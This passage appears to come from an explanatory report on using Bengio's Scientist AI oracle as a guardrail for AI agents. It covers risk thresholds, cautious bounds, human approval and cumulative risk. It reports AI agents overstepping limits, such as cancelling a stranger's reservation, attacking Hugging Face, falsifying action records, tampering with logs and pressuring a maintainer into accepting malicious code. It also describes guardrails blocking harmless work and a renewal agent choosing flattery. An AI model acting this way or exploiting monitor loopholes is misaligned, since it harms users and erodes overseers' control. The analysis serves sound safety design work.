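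Memory needs to be restricted more narrowly, because some stored facts, such as the user's rent and savings, improve the forecast. The translator should still receive these facts, but the wording layer does not need the profile or the history. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest withholding profiles, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for correction.

The product would remember the user's rent but never ask how her search for premises was going, and it would give her the same 20% in the same words as it would give a stranger with the same prospects. Many people would find that cold, and the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o suggests that some would stop using it.

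## The oracle as a guardrail for agents and chatbots

An oracle that returns only probabilities can also check the behavior of another AI, such as a chatbot, or an agent that makes bookings, writes code or changes files for someone. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool of this kind that companies could attach to existing models.

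*AI Safety* describes a case that such a tool should catch. An Australian man asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the first person on the list, which moved him up to third. He had not told it to remove anyone and immediately asked it to undo the change, but it could not restore the cancelled reservation.

### Checking an action before it happens

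With a guardrail, the agent only proposes actions, and the scaffold decides whether to carry them out. For the gym class, the check might run as follows (the probabilities are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below):

1. The agent proposes "Cancel the first reservation on the waiting list."
2. The scaffold holds the action back and looks up a harm H that the designers have named, such as "Someone loses a reservation without agreeing to it."
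3. The scaffold asks the oracle how probable H is if the agent cancels the reservation, and how probable H is if the agent leaves the list alone. The oracle returns 0.97 and 0.01.
4. The scaffold compares the two numbers in log-odds, as it does when deciding whether to release a probability. The increase is 8.07, so with a threshold α of 0.5 it blocks the action.

The guardrail doesn't require anyone to trust the agent, but its designers do have to specify the right harm. If H had covered only losses to the user, the guardrail would have allowed the cancellation, because the person who lost a reservation was a stranger.

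One action can require several queries. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the vulnerability, to interrupt an essential service, and to introduce another weakness. The scaffold then applies fixed criteria to determine whether to let the action proceed, require more checks or a person's approval, or use a safer fallback. A chatbot's reply can go through the same process, with "send this text to the user" as the action.

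### When blocking an action does harm

The rule for releasing answers assumes that nothing bad happens if the system stays silent. But agents often work in places where something bad may happen anyway. For example, an agent that looks after a hospital's booking server with a known security hole might propose installing a patch tonight.

| What H covers | What happens if the scaffold blocks the patch | Risk with the patch | Risk without it | Change in log-odds | Decision |
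|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | Nothing | 0.04 | 0.01 | +1.42 | Block |
| Outages and break-ins | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.85 | Allow |
| Outages and break-ins | The agent cuts the server's outside connections and calls an engineer | 0.05 | 0.02 | +0.95 | Block |

In the first row, the guardrail blocks the patch, which prevents a possible outage but leaves the security hole open, because H doesn't include break-ins. In the second row, H includes them, and the guardrail allows the patch. In the third row, the scaffold has a better alternative than doing nothing, so it blocks the patch again. The proposed action is the same in every row, so the decision depends on what the designers count as harm and what alternative they have prepared.

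Bengio and colleagues say in their 2026 safety paper that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy for such cases, but leave its design open. A single default is unlikely to be enough. For example, stopping is safe before an agent starts to move patient records to a new database, but stopping halfway through could leave some patients with no record in either database. The designers would have to write a default for each stage of a task, and the scaffold should query the oracle for the default's risk too, in case the default is worse than the proposed action.

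*AgentGuard* (2026) adds 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent. Three reviewers judged their effects in 300 runs and found that in 55 of them the agent failed to complete harmless work that it could still have done. The main remaining difficulty was getting the agent to continue safely after a block instead of giving up too early.

An agent can also do harm by failing to do something. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that existing guard models mostly check whether an agent is performing a forbidden action, so they can miss unmet obligations. The hospital's agent might pause the nightly backups to install the patch and never restart them. Pausing them was reasonable, and no later action triggers a check. The scaffold could guard against this by querying the oracle for the probability of H if the agent does nothing more, both at regular intervals and whenever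 the agent declares a task finished.

### The cautious bound from 2024

The guardrail idea goes back to Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories about the world fit the evidence equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member with the correct theory may be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts its most worried member's estimate of the risk, the true risk cannot exceed that estimate. Real theories are not equally plausible, though, and one far-fetched theory could block every action, so the paper counts only theories that the evidence supports well enough.

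In the version for agents, an algorithm ranks the theories by their posterior probability. A theory belongs to the cautious set if its probability is at least a fraction k of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory in the set. Suppose an agent wants to run a clean-up command on a company's files, and there are three theories about what the command does:

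| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes only temporary files | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| It also deletes some old invoices | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| It deletes the whole shared folder | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The ordinary average is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.077. With k at 0.5, the set contains only the first theory and the estimate is 0.01. Lowering k to 0.1 adds the second theory and raises the estimate to 0.10, and lowering it to 0.04 adds the third and raises the estimate to 0.90. The "cautious" estimate can therefore be lower than the average if k is too large.

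If k is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step and for every action. This requires a very small k. With 1,024 theories that are equally likely at the start, a 95% guarantee needs k below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so a theory with one twenty-thousandth of the total probability could block an action. An oracle that considers every possible causal account of the world would need a far smaller k, and the guarantee fails if the true account has a prior probability of zero.

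A second bound, for independent samples, takes its harm estimate from the theory with the highest product of plausibility and harm. In the example, that is the third theory (0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045), so the estimate is again 0.90. After enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the paper does not specify how much is enough.

### The exploding game

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds in a small game, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns. Each option had ten yes-or-no features, and one of 1,024 possible hidden rules determined which features earned points. The agent learned from its scores and tended to choose the options it expected to earn the most. But if its score on any turn passed a limit, an explosion ended the episode. The researchers set the limit at about the average score of the best option, so that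 earning points conflicted with staying safe, as making a profit sometimes does.

Each guardrail rejected every option whose estimated risk of explosion was above a threshold. One estimated the risk with an ordinary average over the possible rules, and another used the true rule, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. With strict thresholds, neither allowed many explosions. With a threshold of 0.1, even the guardrail that used the true rule allowed many, because an agent that takes a risk of 0.1 on each of 25 turns has a 1 − 0.9²⁵ = 93% chance of at least one explosion.

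The cautious guardrail's results depended strongly on k. With k close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died or earned much. With k close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the ordinary average, sometimes better on both safety and points and sometimes worse on both. The bound for independent samples was about as conservative as the cautious guardrail with a low k, although the game's data were not independent.

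For options whose true risk was 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when k was large. It overestimated risk in most cases overall, but mainly for less dangerous options, where caution matters less.

The game therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious set to a plain average. It was also an easy case, since a computer can calculate the probability of all 1,024 rules. The 2026 safety paper's guardrail uses the Predictor's own probability, which corresponds to the average, so any extra caution has to come from a low threshold α.

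The cautious set has a clear advantage in one situation. Suppose the hospital learns about lost bookings only through an error log. The theories "H means that patients lose bookings" and "H means that the log reports lost bookings" fit the data equally well while the log works. They disagree only about actions that would stop it from working. If the two theories are equally likely and only the first predicts harm from such an action, averaging them halves the first theory's risk estimate. A cautious set that contains both uses the higher estimate, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the log.

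### What researchers have tested since

A working Scientist AI guardrail would be much better evidence than a game, but LawZero does not appear to have published a test of one. As of late November 2026, its research page describes guardrails for agents as an expected use, and Be Giant reported the same month that the system was still under construction. The existing tests use ordinary language models or fixed rules.

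*OSGuard* (2026) uses a language model to check agents operating a computer. The model receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same screen. This helps reduce abandoned work because the agent learns what was wrong.

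Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a harmful proposal will pass. Suppose a guardrail mistakenly passes 2% of harmful proposals, and an agent keeps revising a harmful plan without intending to deceive. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 versions passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. A scaffold should therefore limit the number of revisions and switch to the default action when the agent reaches it.

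Fixed rules work very well where they apply. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), agents without such rules violated code-enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. The rules made those violations impossible. Agents with the rules also completed at least as much of their work, although several of the improvements were not statistically significant. A scaffold should use a line of code, not the oracle, to check whether a payment exceeds the user's limit. The oracle is more useful for harms that no simple rule describes, such as a message that will frighten a patient.

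### What the agent writes about its own action

An agent usually gives reasons for what it proposes, and those reasons can mislead a guardrail. Suppose the hospital's agent wants to replace the old booking database and adds, "I have made a full backup." With a backup, the risk of permanently losing bookings is 0.01. Without one it is 0.40. If such claims by the agent are true 90% of the time, the right estimate is

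0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049.

The Predictor can reach this number if the context contains the communication act "The agent wrote that it had made a full backup." If the translator instead enters the agent's claim as a fact, the same error that can inflate a user's hopes for her bakery, the Predictor returns 0.01. If the risk of leaving the old database alone is also 0.01, the scaffold calculates no increase in risk and approves the action. With the correct record, the increase is 1.63 and the scaffold blocks the action.

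A program can often settle the matter by looking for the backup, trying to restore a few bookings from it, and recording the result in factual syntax as a program's output. The details of the proposed action should also come from the software that will execute it, not from the agent's description. *AI Safety* reports that investigators found about 7% of the OpenAI agents that attacked the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 had tested a way to falsify records of their actions.

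A justification recorded as a communication act can even count against the agent. In the period before that attack, one agent noted in its reasoning that the action was outside the intended scope, then added, "Peers doing it. We should continue." Given this as a record of what an agent wrote shortly before acting, an accurate Predictor should raise its estimate of harm. The same words would support the action if they were treated as a fact about what is acceptable.

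The formal safety analysis excludes adversarial queries, so it offers limited assurance for a guardrail that receives text from an untrusted agent in nearly every query. Training can unintentionally make this worse. If developers reward an agent for completing tasks, a blocked action reduces its reward, so training favours proposals that pass, whether because they are safe or because the guardrail misjudges them. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Consequence-invariance does not help, because it restricts the Predictor's training, not the agent's.

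### Asking a person to approve

A scaffold can pass doubtful cases to a person. *AI Safety* lists human approval as one possible outcome of a check, and has people choose in advance which decisions require it. The person brings common sense and responsibility, but may have less information about the action than the oracle has.

The approver typically sees a message from the agent, such as "The backup is complete and the new database is ready. Approve the switch?" The agent's claims were carefully labelled for the oracle, but the approver reads them as plain statements. Even if every sentence is true, the agent has chosen which facts to mention, and a selection of true facts can be very persuasive. *AI Safety* describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent used misleading messages to press the maintainer of a real public software project to accept a malicious change,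 and continued after someone had identified the harmful code.

The number of requests matters as well. Suppose an organisation's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the guardrail sends the approver 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. The approver receives about 109 requests, 9 of them harmful. Someone who approves them all without reading will be right about eleven times out of twelve, and will probably come to trust the agent's explanations.

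A better approval screen would begin with the exact action, what the person could not undo, and the results of any checks run by code. It would then give the oracle's estimates for both the action and the default, for example "4.9% risk of losing bookings if you approve, 1% if you wait until morning." Fixed templates can produce all of this without a language model. The screen would leave out the agent's prose, or show it last and under the agent's name. The approver would still have to judge whether the new database is worth the extra risk.

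### How small risks add up

A guardrail that judges every action correctly can still allow a disaster. Suppose the risk of H is 0.1% when an agent starts a long task, and each step raises the log-odds by 0.05. With α at 0.5, every step is far below the threshold, so the scaffold approves them all. After 100 steps the log-odds are

ln(0.001/0.999) + 100 × 0.05 = −6.91 + 5 = −1.91,

which is a risk of about 13%.

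| Approved steps | Risk of H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.16% |
| 50 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 12.9% |

The scaffold misses the gradual rise in risk because it compares each step only with skipping that step. The hundredth step raises the risk from 12.4% to 12.9%, which looks as harmless as the first step did. An approver who sees one step at a time has the same difficulty, so the approval screen should also show how far the risk has risen since the task began.

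Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate condition on the whole trajectory. Even with the ideal posterior Pₙ, the total increase in log-odds over the entire deployment must stay within their limit, A_safe. Further training can't ensure this, since the Predictor's probabilities in the example are already perfect. Designers have to check or assume the condition for each harm and each way of using the system.

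They could enforce it with a budget. If A_safe is 1 and a task has at most 100 steps, each step may add 0.01, which keeps a starting risk of 0.1% below 0.28%. Alternatively, the scaffold could keep a running total and stop approving risky steps once the agent has used up the budget. Bengio and colleagues mention both approaches but leave several details to future work, including when to reset the total. If a chatbot's total reset with every new conversation, it could use the full budget on the same user every day.

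Budgets also require a very accurate oracle. An increase of 0.01 in log-odds raises a risk of 0.100% to only 0.101%, and a small error in either estimate would hide the change.

The increases in risk from individual actions must also add up to the total, and Bengio and colleagues say that a concrete design would have to establish this. For example, copying patient records to an empty folder and opening an empty folder to the public may each add almost no risk, but doing both to the same folder exposes the records. The oracle can detect the danger if the context for the second query includes the first action. The paper makes the history of earlier queries an optional part of the context, but a guardrail for agents could hardly work without it.

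### The mental-health chatbot

A chatbot can do harm in the same gradual way. Months of replies that encourage someone's suspicion of their family may be harmful, even if each reply may be nearly harmless alone. The mental-health example that accompanies the safety theorem involves this kind of harm, which occurs only if the guardrail wrongly passes 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors.

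This number describes how rare dangerous Predictors would be among the possible results of training, not the probability that a user comes to harm. Bengio and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

Independence would be a poor assumption for a chatbot. Because the Predictor has no memory, a guardrail that misjudges one user's conversation will misjudge the same conversation with anyone else, and similar conversations will often produce similar mistakes. The result depends almost entirely on how many of the 10,000 errors are really separate:

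| How the errors are related | Separate errors needed | Share of Predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Every error is independent | 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Errors repeat across users but not across turns | 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| One blind spot causes them all | 1 | 10⁻² |

If the errors all came from a single blind spot, such as a general tendency to underrate slow harm from agreeable replies, one Predictor in a hundred would be dangerous, and adding more users would not make dangerous Predictors rarer. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues define the relevant quantity as the effective number of independent errors that must occur together, but they do not estimate it for the chatbot. Researchers could start estimating it by writing many different conversations that end in slow psychological harm and checking whether a guardrail's errors are scattered or it fails on nearly all of them.

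### What an impossibility proof rules out

Better training could remove a particular blind spot, but no guardrail can be perfect for every program that an agent might run. In their November paper *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove this for guardrails that inspect each program before it runs. They call a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. A program counts as dangerous if it computes the same thing as a known dangerous program, even if its code is different.

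No guardrail algorithm can be both sound and complete in this sense, because it could then decide whether any given program behaves like the dangerous one. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. An algorithm that could would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Under the proof, a guardrail can still be sound, for example by blocking everything, or complete, for example by allowing everything, but not both. A more useful sound guardrail might run only programs it can prove harmless, but the theorem implies that it will sometimes block harmless programs too. Designers therefore have to choose which kind of error they prefer, and a good default action matters even more if the guardrail is sound.

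The result also assumes programs with unlimited time and memory. Real computers have limits, and Franco and Gershenson show that the question then becomes decidable in principle if the definition of danger has matching limits. Deciding it can still be hopelessly slow. In their model, an agent whose context holds 10 entries, each a number from 0 to 97, might need up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ rounds before a simulation could declare it safe. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. Many practical cases may still be easy. For example, enforcing a rule against payments above $500 doesn't require analyzing arbitrary programs if the agent can make payments only through a form that code checks.

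A probability-only oracle does not contradict the proof, because it isn't designed to sort all programs perfectly. It might return 0.03 for a program that turns out to be dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues promise at most that such errors will rarely combine into serious harm. Franco and Gershenson discuss several weaker, probabilistic definitions of safety and find that they either take a lot of resources to check or are easy to cheat. One requires only that dangerous behaviour be rare across the inputs people are likely to give an agent. That standard is reasonable for accidents but offers little protection against someone deliberately looking for the rare inputs that cause dangerous behaviour.

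## Building an agent from the oracle's predictions

*AI Safety* describes a guardrail that estimates both the benefits and the harms of a proposed action. A scaffold with these estimates hardly needs another AI to choose the action. A few lines of ordinary code can turn the oracle into an agent by listing the possible actions, querying the oracle about each one and carrying out the best.

### The policy as a formula

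A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Let c be the context, A the list of candidate actions, G the goal, H the harm and h the highest acceptable risk of harm. The scaffold then follows the policy

π(c) = argmax Q(G | c, do(a)), taken over the actions a in A for which Q(H | c, do(a)) < h.

"Argmax" means the action with the highest value. The scaffold discards every action that is too likely to cause harm, then takes whichever remaining action is most likely to achieve the goal. If none remains, it falls back on a default.

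The oracle contributes only two probabilities per action, so evaluating 50 actions takes 100 queries. The scaffold supplies everything else, including the list of actions (often from a language model), the wording of G and H, the threshold, the default and the instruction to take the highest number.

As with the bakery user's question about quitting, the do(...) makes the oracle treat the action as a choice and not as evidence. Suppose a company sends discounts mainly to customers who are about to leave. In its records, customers who received a discount may have renewed less often than others, even if the discount persuaded some to stay. Without the do(...), the agent would avoid sending discounts, one of its most useful actions.

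For longer tasks, each candidate can be a whole plan. Four options at each of five steps already make 4⁵ = 1,024 plans, so the scaffold would need a way to discard most of them early.

### Four messages to a customer

Suppose a customer has opened a language-learning app on only 4 of the last 90 days. Her $120 annual subscription ends on Friday, and she writes to ask whether it is worth keeping. The agent's goal is "The customer renews the subscription", the harm is "The customer makes a formal complaint", and the threshold is 0.05. All the probabilities about this customer are invented.

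| Message | Renewal | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: "You opened the app on 4 of the last 90 days. Another year costs $120." | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Cheaper plan: "You could pay $5 a month instead and cancel whenever you like." | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Flattery: "You have a real gift for languages. It would be a shame to stop now." | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Threat: "If you leave, we will charge a $60 closing fee." | 0.60 | 0.20 |

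The scaffold rejects the threat because it risks a complaint. Of the other three messages, the flattering one is the most likely to work, so the agent sends it.

All eight probabilities may be correct. The oracle only predicted, accurately, that flattery would work. If a less accurate oracle had given the flattering message a probability of only 0.30, the agent would have offered the cheaper plan, so in this case a more accurate oracle makes the agent more manipulative.

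Imitation plays no part in the choice either. If an untrained program generated the candidates by stringing together random words, nearly all of them would be gibberish. But if the list were long enough to contain the flattering message, the agent would still pick it, because customers respond to it. The flattery comes from the goal and the search, so removing all human flattery from the model that drafts the messages would only make the search take longer.

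In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio distinguishes the same two causes in today's models, imitation and the pursuit of rewards. He expects larger models trained for longer to be better at finding actions that achieve their goals. The renewal agent's search is much cruder, but an auditor can read its goal in the code.

LawZero writes that its design produces "neither sycophant nor schemer, but it does not thereby produce a saint". That describes the oracle well, but the company that wrote "renews the subscription" has still built a sycophantic agent around it.

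### Counting a false belief as a harm

To remedy this, the designers could add a particular false belief to the harms, such as "The customer thinks she will probably be able to hold a conversation within a year". The oracle gives someone who studies as rarely as she does only a 0.05 chance of that. The general statement "The customer ends up with a false belief" would not work, because everyone has some false beliefs and so it is nearly certain to be true whatever the agent does.

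She may well believe this already. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| Message | Renewal | Has the false belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Facts | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Cheaper plan | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Flattery | 0.55 | 0.85 |

If the scaffold rejects every message after which the probability of the false belief is above 0.20, only the facts pass. If it compares each message with sending nothing, as the guardrail does, flattery fails because it raises the log-odds of the false belief by 1.33, above the threshold of 0.5. The cheaper plan doesn't raise them, so the agent sends it and she stays as mistaken as before. The company then profits from a false belief it did not cause. A more accurate oracle would not settle whether the company should have corrected her, which is a question of ethics and consumer law.

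The new harm also covers only the belief its designers named. "You have a real gift for languages" is too vague for any single false belief to capture what is wrong with it. Once the scaffold blocks messages that make her overestimate her chance of holding a conversation, the search selects whichever permitted message works best. That might be a message about how impressed her friends will be, or a true remark about the one lesson in which she scored well. The persuasion experiments showed that true statements can be very persuasive.

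Bengio argued in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes a podcast, that designers can describe harm in ordinary language instead of mathematics, because the oracle's uncertainty about what they meant will usually make the guardrail more cautious. For the customer, that caution can backfire. If the oracle gave equal weight to "any false belief" (0.99) and "the false belief about conversation" (0.10), its estimate for the plain facts would be

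0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.545,

and a scaffold with a limit of 0.20 would block even the honest message.

Changing the goal may work better than adding harms. With the goal "The customer renews and is glad a year later that she did", the probabilities might be 0.12 for the facts, 0.28 for the cheaper plan and 0.15 for flattery. The agent would then offer the cheaper plan even if nobody had listed false beliefs as a harm. Flattery could still achieve this goal if a year of compliments kept her glad, but persuading her to buy something she will regret no longer counts as success. A company that cares mostly about this quarter's renewals may prefer the original goal.

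### Bengio's plan for a safe agent

Bengio has presented the oracle as a step towards agents since at least April 2025. In a talk that month, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he suggested that a path to safe agents might start with building non-agentic AI. In a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he called the oracle one piece of the puzzle. He said developers would also have to design agents that don't exploit the guardrail's weaknesses, and that he had plans for this.

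In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said the next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantees. It begins with what he called "agentic questions", such as how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, recalled that people had once criticised the oracle for being too easy to turn into an agent in this way. Bengio agreed that the method was much the same and said the important thing was to prevent over-optimisation.

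Suppose the agent instead considers 1,000 candidate messages, and ten of them would be very effective because they deceive the customer. If the guardrail misses each of the ten with a probability of 5%, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. If any get through, the agent will probably choose one of them. The search therefore tends to select messages that the guardrail wrongly allowed.

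Bengio proposed two defences. In the first, the system estimates how reliable each of its probabilities is. If it estimated an action's risk of harm at 0.02 but could only narrow the correct figure to between 0.01 and 0.30, a scaffold with a limit of 0.05 would reject the action.

The second defence is to train the policy and the guardrail as one neural network that answers two kinds of question. The developers could then keep the policy from optimising hard where the harm estimates are unreliable. Bengio considers it hopeless to defend an imperfect guardrail against a fully adversarial agent, so this defence requires the developers to control both the policy and the guardrail. It wouldn't help a company that adds the oracle to somebody else's agent.

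In his account, the policy part gives probabilities of actions. A simple way to set them is to make each permitted message's probability proportional to its chance of success. For the first three messages to the customer, the agent would send the facts 14% of the time, the cheaper plan 33% and the flattery 52%. This agent optimises less hard than one that always sends the message most likely to succeed, so a single error in the guardrail does less damage. It would also get fewer renewals and still flatter about half of such customers.

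Bengio has in mind a guarantee that the system has only an exponentially small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a neural network with random weights could reach only by incredible luck. Like the theorem about the Predictor, this guarantee doesn't cover misuse by people. It also doesn't cover the flattering message, because the company chose the goal.

### What the safety paper says about agents

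The formal paper that followed in July covers much less than the plan because it leaves agentic scaffolds to future work. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact, as they would if two companies' agents negotiated. No paper on the agentic version appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the claim that the guarantees carry over to agents still rests on Bengio's description.

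They may not carry over easily. Bengio and colleagues compare a harmful outcome that is hard to bring about to a needle in a haystack, which a system can find reliably only if it has some signal that it is getting closer. Their training method withholds that signal from the Predictor, but a policy that ranks actions by Q(G | c, do(a)) has such a signal for its goal, G. If some harmful actions are also good ways to reach G, the search will lead towards them, and it would no longer take a coincidence for the policy to propose a harmful action that the guardrail wrongly allows.

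Joint training raises another difficulty, because consequence-invariance rules out rewards for predicted effects as well as real ones. Rewarding the policy part of the network for choosing actions that are predicted to achieve G appears to break this rule. Training it only to reproduce probabilities the oracle had already calculated might be acceptable, but someone would have to show that this doesn't affect the harm estimates in the same network.

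Bengio's account of the training data is easier to reconcile with the paper. He told 80,000 Hours that the system could learn from records of what happened after any agent acted, without acting itself. The renewal agent could study another company's old discount experiments as ordinary data to explain, but could not learn by trying out messages and receiving a reward for each renewal.

### Answers that contain plans

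Some critics think the oracle would be dangerous even if nobody built a policy around it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone asking how cancer can be cured. The answer would be a series of steps, and one of them might be to build an agent that cures cancer.

Another component would have to propose the plan for the oracle to rate, just as it would have to propose answers to any open question, so people could see the plan before anyone carried it out. The scaffold can also query the oracle for the probability of harms such as an AI escaping human oversight. Bengio and colleagues list such an escape among the events their theorem is meant to cover.

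That answers the objection for plans that people can understand, but it is less convincing for a plan that includes 100,000 lines of code. If the scaffold generates a thousand such plans and keeps the one with the highest chance of a cure, it will favour powerful plans, and building a capable agent may well be the most powerful step available. The laboratory would then depend almost entirely on the oracle's estimate of harm from a program whose behaviour may be unlike anything in the oracle's training data. An honest oracle should be uncertain about such a program and a cautious scaffold should reject it, but the scaffold would probably reject many useful plans for the same reason.

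### Where the oracle ends and the agent begins

A related objection is that an oracle and an agent differ mostly in name. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier. If someone connects its output to a board so that the highest-rated move is played each turn, it plays to win, although the program itself hasn't changed.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that agency rests on affordances (the things a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and that each is a matter of degree. The Scientist AI limits affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* approves of this way of describing risk but replies that enough intelligence can easily lead to the other two. To build the renewal agent, its designers only had to add a goal and permission to send messages.

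In his November 2025 talk, Bengio also proposed a way to measure the degree of agency. He supposes that in Go, about one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves to win. Random play would then succeed with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰, which corresponds to about 664 bits of agency. By the same measure, an agent that picks the best of four messages for each of 100 customers has 200 bits, because random choices would match it with probability 4⁻¹⁰⁰. The oracle inside that agent may have none, so a low score for the oracle doesn't show that the complete system has little agency.

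The proponents can accept this, because they want any agency to be in code that people can read. Keeping it there makes a practical difference. The oracle would give the flattering message a 0.55 chance of success whether a marketer, a regulator or the customer herself asked. A language model that had learned to win renewals might give each of them a different answer. A developer can also remove the renewal agent's goal by deleting a line of code, whereas nobody knows how to reliably delete a goal from a trained network.

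This advantage shrinks as the scaffold grows. A formula with one goal and four messages is easy to audit, but a scaffold that uses language models to set its own subgoals, write the candidates and summarise the results would be much harder to check, because much of the agency would again be inside networks that nobody can read.

### Predicting and acting in one network

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Margaret Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some experimental evidence that the abilities to predict and to act can conflict. Li and colleagues compared language models before and after training on human feedback, which turns a model that continues any text into an assistant. The assistants were worse at predicting what comes next in ordinary documents. An assistant's many answers to the same prompt also tended to share certain phrases, as if they followed a common outline. Li and colleagues suggest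 that relying on such an outline makes long answers more coherent but leaves the model less able to predict texts that don't fit it.

Bengio and colleagues cite this work when they distinguish predicting what agents do from being an agent. It supports keeping the oracle away from training that rewards actions. It is also a reason to worry about putting the policy and the guardrail in one network, since learning to act might make the harm estimates worse. The worry doesn't apply to the formula above, because that policy is only another set of predictions, about which actions lead to which results, and needs no training beyond the oracle's own. It is less clear whether the same is true of a network that learns to output actions directly. The experiments tested next-word prediction in the models of 2024, so the findings may not hold for a Predictor with a different objective.

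### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if developers can keep an oracle separate from an agent, they may not want to. The best-known version of this argument is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An AI that only advises has to wait for a person to act, so customers will pay more for one that acts by itself. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to compute, what data to collect and which experiments to run.

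*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* similarly predicts that Bengio's team will always be behind laboratories that let their AI explore. It adds that no amount of passive data reveals what causes what without further assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that an AI relying on these would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

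The objection is too strong in one respect, because the oracle can learn from experiments that other people have run. If a company once sent discounts to a random half of its customers, the oracle can learn the effect of a discount from the records. But if no past experiment answers the question, somebody has to run a new one.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio replies that a good predictor can help choose experiments by estimating their information gain, the amount by which each should reduce uncertainty. Suppose the customer has stopped using the app either because it crashes on her phone or because she is busy, and the two are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. If asking her identifies the cause 90% of the time, it leaves 0.47 bits on average, a gain of 0.53. If the app's crash log is right 99% of the time, checking it leaves 0.08 bits, a gain of 0.92, and doesn't bother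 her. The scaffold would choose the log, and would query the oracle about any harm before checking it.

In an appendix on tool use, Bengio and colleagues set conditions for this kind of search. The scaffold may use a tool only to reduce the error on the current query. The result may enter the Predictor only as context, and a new document must be contextualized first. The result must not be used to train the Predictor to steer the world through its calls. If a learned component picks the tools, it should be judged by how well it improves the fit to the training objective, not by its effects on the world.

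Reading the crash log clearly meets these conditions. Sending 1,000 customers different compliments to see which work best might meet them too, since the results would make the estimate for the next customer more accurate. Only the guardrail could then prevent the experiment, and only if the designers had counted manipulating customers as a harm.

These conditions also make the agent slower to learn. Bengio acknowledged that the Scientist AI would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb more new observations than fit in its context. He hopes to use other researchers' work on continual learning, which lets a model keep learning after its release. He also thinks the Scientist AI could be more capable than current models because it has to reason in explicit, checkable steps, but no published experiment has shown this yet.

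A competitor could update its agent every night based on which messages had led customers to renew. A company using the Scientist AI could do the same by scoring the Predictor on the previous day's sales, and its agent might well improve. But this would break consequence-invariance, and the scoring could then reward the Predictor for shifting its probabilities towards whatever made customers renew.

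## Interfaces that keep the channel to the user narrow

Several designs restrict what can reach the user, so that less depends on whether every layer behind the screen is trustworthy. For example, a wording layer that writes a whole paragraph can praise the user's courage, but it can't do so if the product shows her only "20%".

### Counting bits

Engineers measure a channel's capacity in bits. A channel that can deliver one of N messages carries at most log₂ N bits per message, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a choice among eight answers carries at most 3. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this measure to limit how much a manipulated language model could leak in each message, by having code outside the model reduce the number of possible outputs.

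| What reaches the user | Possible messages | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
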